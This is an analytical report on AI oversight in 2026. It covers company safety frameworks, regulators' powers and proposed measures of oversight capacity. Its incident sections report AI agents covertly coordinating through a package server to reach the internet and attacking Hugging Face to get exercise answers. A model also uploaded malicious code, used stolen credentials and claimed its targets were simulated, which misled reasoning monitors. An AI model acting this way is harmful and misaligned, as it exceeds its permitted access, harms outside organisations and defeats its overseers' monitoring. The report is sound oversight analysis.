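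Later changes tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped promising to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who have regular clearance, and promised to share it with at least 200 employees instead. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

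OpenAI made its promises depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. It also moved the risk of mass persuasion from the framework to its terms of service. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. This last change matters less if the safeguards reduce the risk to what OpenAI used to call medium.

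OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision focused more sharply on the most important risks, set stronger requirements for reducing them, and gave staff clearer guidance. One independent commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

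Google DeepMind also strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. It extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally. The Future of Life Institute praised this, but criticised the company for "backsliding" on its commitment to pause. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted to go ahead.

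In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. This would have raised a count of framework documents.

### When models attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. These cases are a hard test of the frameworks because the companies plainly did not want the break-ins to happen.

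OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the larger attack developed. The attack mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents running on OpenAI's models were supposed to work alone and offline, but in May some began leaving notes for one another on a server that stored software packages. They then used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of the notes and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know about the notes or understand their significance. They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

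By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Many were stuck on a set of hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for the answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

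OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By September Anthropic had found four incidents, all in tests that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet. In the worst one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to the public repository from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

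The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. Anthropic did not find the January attack until August. The attack might not have changed the report's conclusion, since the early version differed from the released model, but Anthropic should have been able to consider it. A company can follow its reporting procedure and still miss important evidence if nobody monitors its tests.

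### Did the frameworks cover these attacks?

Anthropic's framework hardly covered the break-ins at a few companies. None of its four current thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the risks covered by the 2025 version. The closest threshold applies to models whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The break-ins were serious, but far below that level.

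OpenAI's framework came closer, because cybersecurity is one of its three main categories. During development, it requires security controls for models with High capability and extra safeguards for models at the next level, Critical. But OpenAI did not apply the same safeguards in its tests as in its public products, and its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

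Both cases show a weakness in the order of steps. A framework mostly bases safeguards on test results, but companies often switch safeguards off during tests to see what a model can do. The test can then be the most dangerous part of the process, as the UK institute also learned from its incident in July. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed the potential for such severe misbehaviour either, partly because it had never run a test that mixed real and simulated elements and had no legitimate solution.

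Both companies then made substantial changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its cyber tests and some higher-risk training, and built a system to block escape attempts as they happen. Anthropic also asked outside testers to seal their test environments, check that each task is solvable, and tell models what is off limits. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all".

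These changes may not be enough. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. In a recreation of that attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is better but still worrying.

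### When a threshold changed a decision

The strongest evidence that a framework affected a decision comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, although its new rules would otherwise have covered only training and tests. It also applied its strictest security requirements to Astra, which paused many of the model's workloads until they could comply. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

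OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and as of 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses delayed OpenAI more, but they are weaker evidence that the framework influenced it. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons, and it might well have paused after the attack without any framework. The extra monitoring of Astra is easier to attribute to the threshold, because it began when OpenAI decided that the model might have crossed that threshold.

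It is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under the new controls. This was consistent with the promise if those controls met the standard or if Astra turned out to be below the Critical threshold, but OpenAI judged both questions itself.

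Anthropic's best example is its ASL-3 safeguards, which its earlier policy required for models that could help people who have only basic training make weapons. The company believes the policy succeeded in pressing its staff to have such protections ready in time. This claim is plausible, but it comes from the company that wrote the policy, and Anthropic might have built similar safeguards anyway.

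Companies also restrain themselves when no threshold requires it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April, it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A delay is therefore poor evidence that a framework works, unless the company can show which rule led to it.

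### Can staff raise concerns?

Because outsiders see so little, frameworks depend on employees who notice a problem and can report it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Such promises don't always match practice. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy as reasonable but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

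Staff may also need to talk to people outside the company. A company has legitimate reasons to protect secrets, even from evaluators it trusts, but employees who fear punishment for revealing too much may keep quiet about a danger. For METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, the company agreed that employees could share confidential information.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Outsiders rarely get such good access, but investigators with only six days need employees who are willing to tell them where to look.

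## Who can compel an AI developer, and who has done it?

A safety framework works only as long as the company chooses to follow it. An outsider needs legal power to force a developer to act. Trackers often fail to distinguish between a law existing, a body having powers under it, and the body using those powers, which can happen years apart. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A tracker that listed the EU as having a law in 2025 was correct, but nobody could yet fine a developer for breaking those duties.

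| | Law aimed at frontier or general-purpose models | Who can act against a developer | Known uses by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, since August 2026 | Requests for information to more than 30 companies |
| California | Yes, in force since January 2026 | The state's attorney general | None found |
| New York | Yes, signed in December 2025 | Nobody under this law until January 2027 | None possible yet |
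| United Kingdom | None | Nobody can demand access to a model for safety testing | None |
| US federal government | None | The Commerce Department, through export controls | One directive, which led Anthropic to take two models offline |

"None found" means that no public record is easy to find, so a government may still have acted. The strongest action in the table came from a government with no law written for frontier models.

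### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of these rules. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including the UK, France, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The study calls them middle powers because none hosts a frontier developer. It leaves out the United States and China.

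Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They included any document that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such models. The 101 documents they included ranged from criminal statutes to national strategies. They recorded every section on any of four subjects: assessing severe risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each section, they noted who had the duty, how binding it was and what would follow a breach.

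The 587 records consist of 382 provisions and 205 absences. An absence was recorded only after a completed search found nothing. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped extract about 80% of the records. A researcher checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil have more than half of these, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which only six are binding. Four of the six require somebody to carry out a test or check. Only two of those four, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law, apply to the company that built the model.

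Even these two laws cover different models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties, though the developer can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall into the EU's stricter category but outside South Korea's.

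A law can also be too incomplete to enforce. A regulator can enforce a duty to report incidents only if the law specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if it never arrives. Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting, only three give both a deadline and a consequence. The EU can fine the developer of a systemic-risk model for failing to report a serious incident, but the deadline is "without undue delay", so a developer could dispute whether its report was late.

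A simple total would be misleading for the UK, which has 16 of the documents and 44 of the provisions. Twelve of those provisions are binding, but they all come from two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### New AI bodies and older regulators

Schwab and colleagues also listed 144 public bodies that their documents named, and recorded whether each could enforce anything:

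| Bodies | Number | With enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Older bodies that now deal with AI | 113 | About 65 (58%) |
| All | 144 | About 69 (48%) |

The study gives the overall share as a percentage, so the number of older bodies with powers is approximate. But older bodies, such as financial regulators and ministries, are more than four times as likely to have enforcement powers as bodies created for AI. A count of AI institutes therefore covers the kind of body least likely to be able to compel a company to do anything.

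The four new bodies with powers are the EU AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

Labels are also a poor guide to enforcement power. Schwab and colleagues classify nine of the 144 as dedicated AI regulators, but five have no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute and the institutes of Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these bodies, only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can find a dangerous flaw and publish it, but they need a company's cooperation or another agency's power to get it fixed.

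Most of the duties Schwab and colleagues found fall on organisations that use AI, such as banks, courts and government departments, not on developers. They warn against treating this wider pattern as a "failed attempt" to govern models. Governments may have chosen it deliberately. A financial regulator can easily question a bank in its own country about the AI it uses, but has no such power over a developer in California.

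This is a good defence of where the duties fall, but a weaker one of institutes that test frontier models and cannot act on the results. The study describes their problem as one of mandate, not technical skill. If that is right, hiring more testers would not solve it, but a short law giving the institutes more authority might.

The study codes what documents require, which can understate or overstate a body's power in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. Conversely, a body may have strong powers on paper but no staff to use them. The framework also borrows from the EU's AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU covers so much of it. The study excluded defence and national security law, so it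 would have missed a power like the one the United States used in June 2026.

### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office gained four main powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for a Chinese business news site, set out:

- Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to do so.
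- Article 93 lets it order a company to take corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market.
- Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

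Article 92 lets the office test a model without relying on the developer's goodwill, a power the British and American institutes lack. Using that power well takes people, though, and the unit that would do the testing had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### What the EU AI Office has done

The office's only known uses of its powers so far are requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the first ones on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The formal requests suggest that the office now expects companies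 to have their documents ready.

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, so it has a stronger reason to answer truthfully than it would if a journalist sent the questions or an institute invited it to cooperate.

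Ten days later, when a reporter asked about the OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. Regnier's statement was a threat, so a tracker should not record it as a use of the power.

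In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, which is a small sign that it judges what it receives rather than only collecting paperwork.

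It is unclear whether the questions about these incidents were part of the August round or came later, so trackers could reach different totals for the same work.

Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, while OpenAI's attack happened during tests and mainly involved a research model the company never planned to release. If the office lacks authority over such tests, it cannot use its strongest powers on some of developers' most dangerous work.

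The office has to learn about a problem before it can act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The attack came before the office's powers began, so it is not a fair test of how the office uses them. Since August the office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models. These channels may matter more than further letters, because a developer is unlikely to mention a problem that nobody knows to ask about.

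### California and New York

California was the first American state to pass a law aimed at frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and signed the current one, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Schwab and colleagues, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation.

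Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own published framework faced only criticism. California's law lets the attorney general take such a company to court, though the maximum penalty is low for companies of this size.

Finding out whether California has used the law is much harder than finding out what the law requires. A lawsuit would be public, but developers' incident reports are confidential, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the state has received no reports or has received several and dealt with them quietly.

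New York's RAISE Act has similar aims to California's law but higher penalties for repeated violations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's ordinary deadline of 15 days. But it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so throughout 2026 a count of state AI laws includes one that no official can enforce.

### Britain relies on requests

The UK institute has "no legal power to compel companies to share models", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, and it lost early access to some models for several weeks during a dispute in the autumn of 2026. In September, before that dispute, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents,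 and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements".

The UK government wanted to lead on AI regulation, but by October ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

On 29 November the AI Security Institute sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published it the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and a research director, Nate Burnikell, warned that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) includes extracts on these technical limits and on how far AI already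 carries out AI development, but no extracts requesting new legal powers.

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded by calling on the G20 countries to agree on four principles, including that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check how they manage risks. At home, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models.

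The announcement contains no new power over developers. Its legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, which will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That could help a hospital recover from an attack by an AI agent, but it would not let the institute inspect the model behind the agent. If a developer refused to let independent experts check it, enforcing the principle that they can would require a power to inspect its model. Britain could create that power by law without waiting for the G20.

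### How the US government took two models offline

The American case began when Amazon, a partner of and investor in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* describes what followed, mostly from the accounts of unnamed officials and other insiders.

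On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions. He told Amodei to expect a letter imposing sweeping export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Amodei read the letter that evening and realised that complying meant taking the models offline. When he called Lutnick back, Lutnick told him this was the aim.

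Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and tried to show that it had already fixed the problem. The US institute and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, according to an American official, and Anthropic made more. The heads of several agencies gradually approved the result, and the models returned on 1 July.

The institute seems to have had a smaller role in the original decision than this account suggests. After the Commerce Department used its power, Anthropic needed the testers' approval, and their objections led to further fixes. For less than three weeks, the government backed its technical experts with legal authority. The institute's voluntary agreements and budget were the same before, during and after that period.

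In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", but the company complied.

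OpenAI received a request, not an order, and the government's testing framework was voluntary. But the directive had just taken Anthropic's two best products offline overnight, which probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse, though OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release. A count of enforcement actions would include the directive but not the request, even though both kept a leading model from most customers.

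These were among the strongest interventions by any government in 2026, and counts of institutes or pledges would not have predicted them. The United States had one institute in June, as it had since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, neither of which gave the government any power to stop a release. A list of the Commerce Department's existing legal powers would have been a better guide, but only if someone had realised that officials might apply export controls to a chatbot.

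### Lawsuits by states and a fine that did not last

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

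States can sue a company for misleading customers without a special law for frontier models, so a count of AI laws would not show that these nine states could act. The suits could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents and change its product, which is more than most safety institutes can do. The claims are still allegations, so a tracker should record the suits separately from any court findings that OpenAI broke the law.

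A court can also overturn a penalty after trackers have counted it. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. A 2025 list of the few fines against leading AI developers would have included this one and would now be out of date.

### Bills that would create new powers

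Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have each drafted a bill that would put binding duties on developers, including some of the strictest in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Brazil's bill dates from 2023. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect it to advance in its present form. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, leaving the country with no rules that met the study's criteria.

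In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, which is a serious sum for most companies but less than the EU's maximum penalty for the largest developers. Congress is deadlocked over AI bills, so this one is unlikely to become law soon.

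Companies may change their practices to head off a bill, but officials can't enforce it until it becomes law. Trackers that count bills together with laws make governments look most powerful where politicians are still debating whether to grant any powers.

### How to read a count of enforcement actions

Enforcement actions are closer to real oversight than institutes or signatures, because each one shows somebody using a power. But the number of actions is the product of three other numbers: how many times companies break the rules, what share of those breaches the regulator finds, and what share of the ones it finds it acts on. Very different regulators can end up with the same total, as these invented figures show:

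| Invented regulator | Breaches | Share it finds | Share of those it acts on | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies fear it | 2 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| It is still building its cases | 20 | 50% | 10% so far | 1 |
| It is weak | 100 | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The same applies to a total of zero. Companies may be obeying the law because they expect to be caught, or the regulator may be waiting for a strong case, or may be unable or unwilling to act.

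Other evidence can help tell these apart. If journalists, victims or the companies themselves reveal most of the breaches, the regulator is probably finding few on its own. A patient regulator should escalate over time from requests to inspections to orders, while a weak one is more likely to send another request. Deterrence is the hardest to show because companies rarely announce that they changed their plans out of concern about the regulator.

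Four months after the EU AI Office gained its powers, its record is more consistent with patience than with deterrence. It asked questions within weeks and did not accept incomplete answers from two of the largest developers. But this record is also consistent with a small office that can write letters but would struggle to test a model. If the office has still only made requests by late 2027, despite further serious incidents, weakness will be the more likely explanation.

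Counting formal actions also gives a letter the same weight as a ban. By that count, the EU leads the US federal government by more than 30 to one. Yet the EU's requests are not known to have removed any model from sale, while the single US directive took two models offline within a day.

A forceful action can also be a mistake. After the directive, cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness as Anthropic's. The weakness may still have been dangerous, and their claim could have been a reason to act against the other companies too, but it raises doubts about why the government singled out one developer. An American official told Axios that the government had run its own tests rather than relying on Amazon's word alone, but the public has seen too little of that evidence to judge whether it justified taking the models offline.

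The directive also followed little formal procedure. Anthropic learned of it by telephone and received the letter the same day, and there was no published standard for what would be enough to get its models back. People familiar with the talks told Axios that future cases need a clear process with timelines. The speed would be easy to defend if the models had posed an immediate danger. If they had not, the directive is much stronger evidence that the government could stop a developer than that it could judge when it should.

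## How could oversight capacity be measured better?

An enforcement record shows what an overseer has done, but not whether it could handle a harder case next year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do AI research, similarly distinguishes the capacity to oversee from actual oversight, since an organisation may be able to oversee something but not do it because of cost or negligence. It also defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. If an institute keeps the same hundred testers while developers release twice as many models, the gap grows.

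No single number can cover all this, but a short set of measures could. Overseers and developers already hold most of the information for these eight:

| Measure | Definition | Data source | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff by skill | Full-time staff who can test models, split by field, such as cybersecurity or biology | Payroll and job records | Job titles hide differences in ability |
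| Money spent | Actual yearly spending on oversight, with salaries and computing shown separately | Audited accounts | Waste looks like effort |
| Days of access | Working days that testers had with a model before its release | Dated logs from the tester and the developer | Testers may have seen very little in that time |
| Depth of access | What testers could examine, from the public interface to the model's weights | Access agreements and testers' own accounts | Developers can grant access for show |
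| Share of findings acted on | Serious flaws that the developer fixed and the tester rechecked, divided by all the serious flaws reported | The tester's log | Testers can raise it by reporting easy problems |
| Powers held | Whether the overseer can demand information, inspect a model, delay a release or impose a fine | Laws and regulations | A power may exist only on paper |
| Powers used | Each formal action, with its severity and outcome | Public registers and court records | Easy cases raise the total |
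| Protection from pressure | Who can dismiss the overseer's head, cut its budget or block a report, and whether companies fund it | Laws, contracts and staff surveys | Informal pressure leaves few records |

### How each measure can mislead

Headcount is a poor guide to skill. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a particularly acute shortage of expertise in AI agents among the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act. It cites a proposal for 100 full-time staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which had 36 when enforcement began. Hiring 64 lawyers would meet that target without making the unit better at testing agents. Counting staff by field would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the staff in each field were good at their jobs. A reviewer could check that by asking a sample of them to reproduce a test with a known result.

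Spending has a similar problem, because an institute that pays twice the going rate for computing power will seem to have twice as much of it. Even so, the amount an institute spent is a better measure than the amount a minister announced.

The two measures of access, its length and its type, only make sense together. A developer could look generous for giving testers 30 days if a table left out that they only had a public chatbot, or for giving them the model's weights if it left out that they only had two days. Even a table with both measures can mislead, because testers who have the weights but too little computing power to run experiments can do little with them. Overseers should therefore also record what they asked for and didn't get.

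The share of findings acted on comes closest to showing whether oversight changes anything, but the figure depends heavily on who reports it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries' financial systems and recommend improvements. *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (Oura and Towe, 2021) reports that almost 95% of the national authorities that replied to a 2019 survey said they had partly or fully carried out the recommendations. Later assessment teams found somewhat lower rates in countries outside the advanced economies and the most important financial centres.

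Oura and Towe point out that even an accurate rate can overstate the influence of advice, because a government may have been planning the change already. It can also understate that influence if rejected advice started a useful debate. For AI, the definition in the table requires testers to recheck each repair, so that a developer can't raise its score by declaring a problem solved.

A regulator can have strong legal powers but no staff to use them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), which tracks laws on misinformation, warns that formal powers "do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity". Enforcement may also be easier to see in countries that report it well, so a low total could reflect poor records. The study recommends also collecting data on staffing, funding, caseloads and outcomes. Caseloads would be particularly useful for AI because, without them, a regulator that closes ten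 simple cases about missing paperwork will look more active than one that spends the year on a dangerous model.

Independence is the hardest of the eight to measure. For example, an organisation chart would not show the US institute's informal ties to the White House. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the institute harder to abolish, but officials could still pressure its staff. An anonymous staff survey might detect such pressure, although people who fear for their jobs may not trust that it is anonymous.

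Secrecy can lower an overseer's score on almost every measure, however good its work. Someone with a security clearance should therefore check the work of a body such as the National Security Agency, because assuming that secret work is good is as unjustified as assuming it doesn't exist.

### Can a strong score make up for a weak one?

Anyone who collects several measures will want to combine them into one number. The choice of method can reverse a ranking, as these two invented bodies show. Each has a score from 0 (none) to 4 (excellent) in four areas:

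| | Staff | Money | Access | Authority | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Body B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Body A resembles a well-funded research institute with no legal powers, and Body B resembles a modest regulator. A has the higher average score, but its lowest score is below B's.

An average is right when a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Money can often make up for a shortage of staff, since an institute with few experts can hire contractors. If the job is to warn the public about dangerous models, A's lack of authority may not matter much, and A is the better body.

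The lowest score is the right measure when a job needs every part at once. Stopping an unwilling developer from releasing a dangerous model requires both finding the danger and having the power to act on it. A would find the danger but could only ask the developer not to release the model. B could do both, though perhaps not well. This assumes that a score of 2 is good enough, which the lowest score doesn't show.

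A could also lose its 4 for access because, without authority, it depends on developers' goodwill, as the UK institute discovered in September 2026. If developers stopped cooperating, A's scores would become 4, 4, 0 and 0, and its average would fall to 2, the same as B's.

The lowest score ignores the other three. If A lost most of its experts and its staff score fell from 4 to 1, its lowest score would still be 0. A compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. It gives A a 0 and B a 2. If A then gained a little authority and scored 1 for it, its geometric mean would jump to about 2.8, the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 4 × 1. This counts A's other strengths once it has some authority, but the result depends heavily on whether one assessor gave A a 0 or a 1.

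A real set of ratings has the same problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, and keeps the six ratings separate. Converting them to numbers from 3 (strong) to 0 (failing) gives this:

| | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1.5 | 1 |
| UK institute | 1.2 | 0 |
| Companies' voluntary commitments | 0.3 | 0 |

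Judged by its lowest score, the UK institute is no better than the companies' own promises. That is fair as a judgment of its power to stop a model, which was rated as failing, but it ignores the institute's adequate rating on accountability. A single analyst assigned the ratings and recommends that others repeat the exercise.

The safest choice is to publish all the scores and combine them only for a stated purpose. A legislator deciding whether to give an institute new powers needs to see a score of zero on one measure, which an average of 3 would not show.

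### Scoring a country's whole system

Body A's lack of authority matters less if another agency in the same country can act on its findings. Suppose Body C, a trade ministry, scores 1 for staff, 3 for money, 0 for access and 4 for authority. A and C each have a lowest score of 0, but together they have a 4 in every area, as long as C acts on A's findings.

A score for the whole system therefore needs a fifth area for how well the agencies are connected. A country might score 0 if its testers have no route to the agency with legal power, and 4 if a law sends serious findings to that agency within days and officials have used the procedure successfully. If the connection between A and C scores 1, the system's lowest score is also 1, however good the two bodies are. The United States would have scored well on this only briefly, in June 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that the legal connection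 was usually missing elsewhere too.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already sends teams of foreign experts to examine how a whole country regulates radiation, whichever agencies do the work. In South Africa, a team found the National Nuclear Regulator effective but thought the health department's radiation control directorate could improve, according to Engineering News' *IAEA says SA nuclear regulator effective, but warns on control gaps*. A review of the nuclear regulator alone would have missed the weaker agency.

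Oversight capacity should sometimes be measured above the level of a single country. Euro area governments have handed much of their bank supervision to shared European bodies. Under the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021), assessors examine those bodies once at the European level, then look at what each country still does itself. The same approach would suit AI in the EU. Assessors could examine the EU AI Office once, then credit France and every other member state with what the office can do to a developer.

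Scoring a whole system also makes it easier to overrate a government's capacity, because almost every country has some agency that could in theory act. To prevent this, reviewers can choose one task, such as delaying the release of a dangerous model, and ask officials who would carry out each step. If the testers and the trade ministry each say the other is responsible, the country doesn't have a working system.

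### What assessors found in aviation

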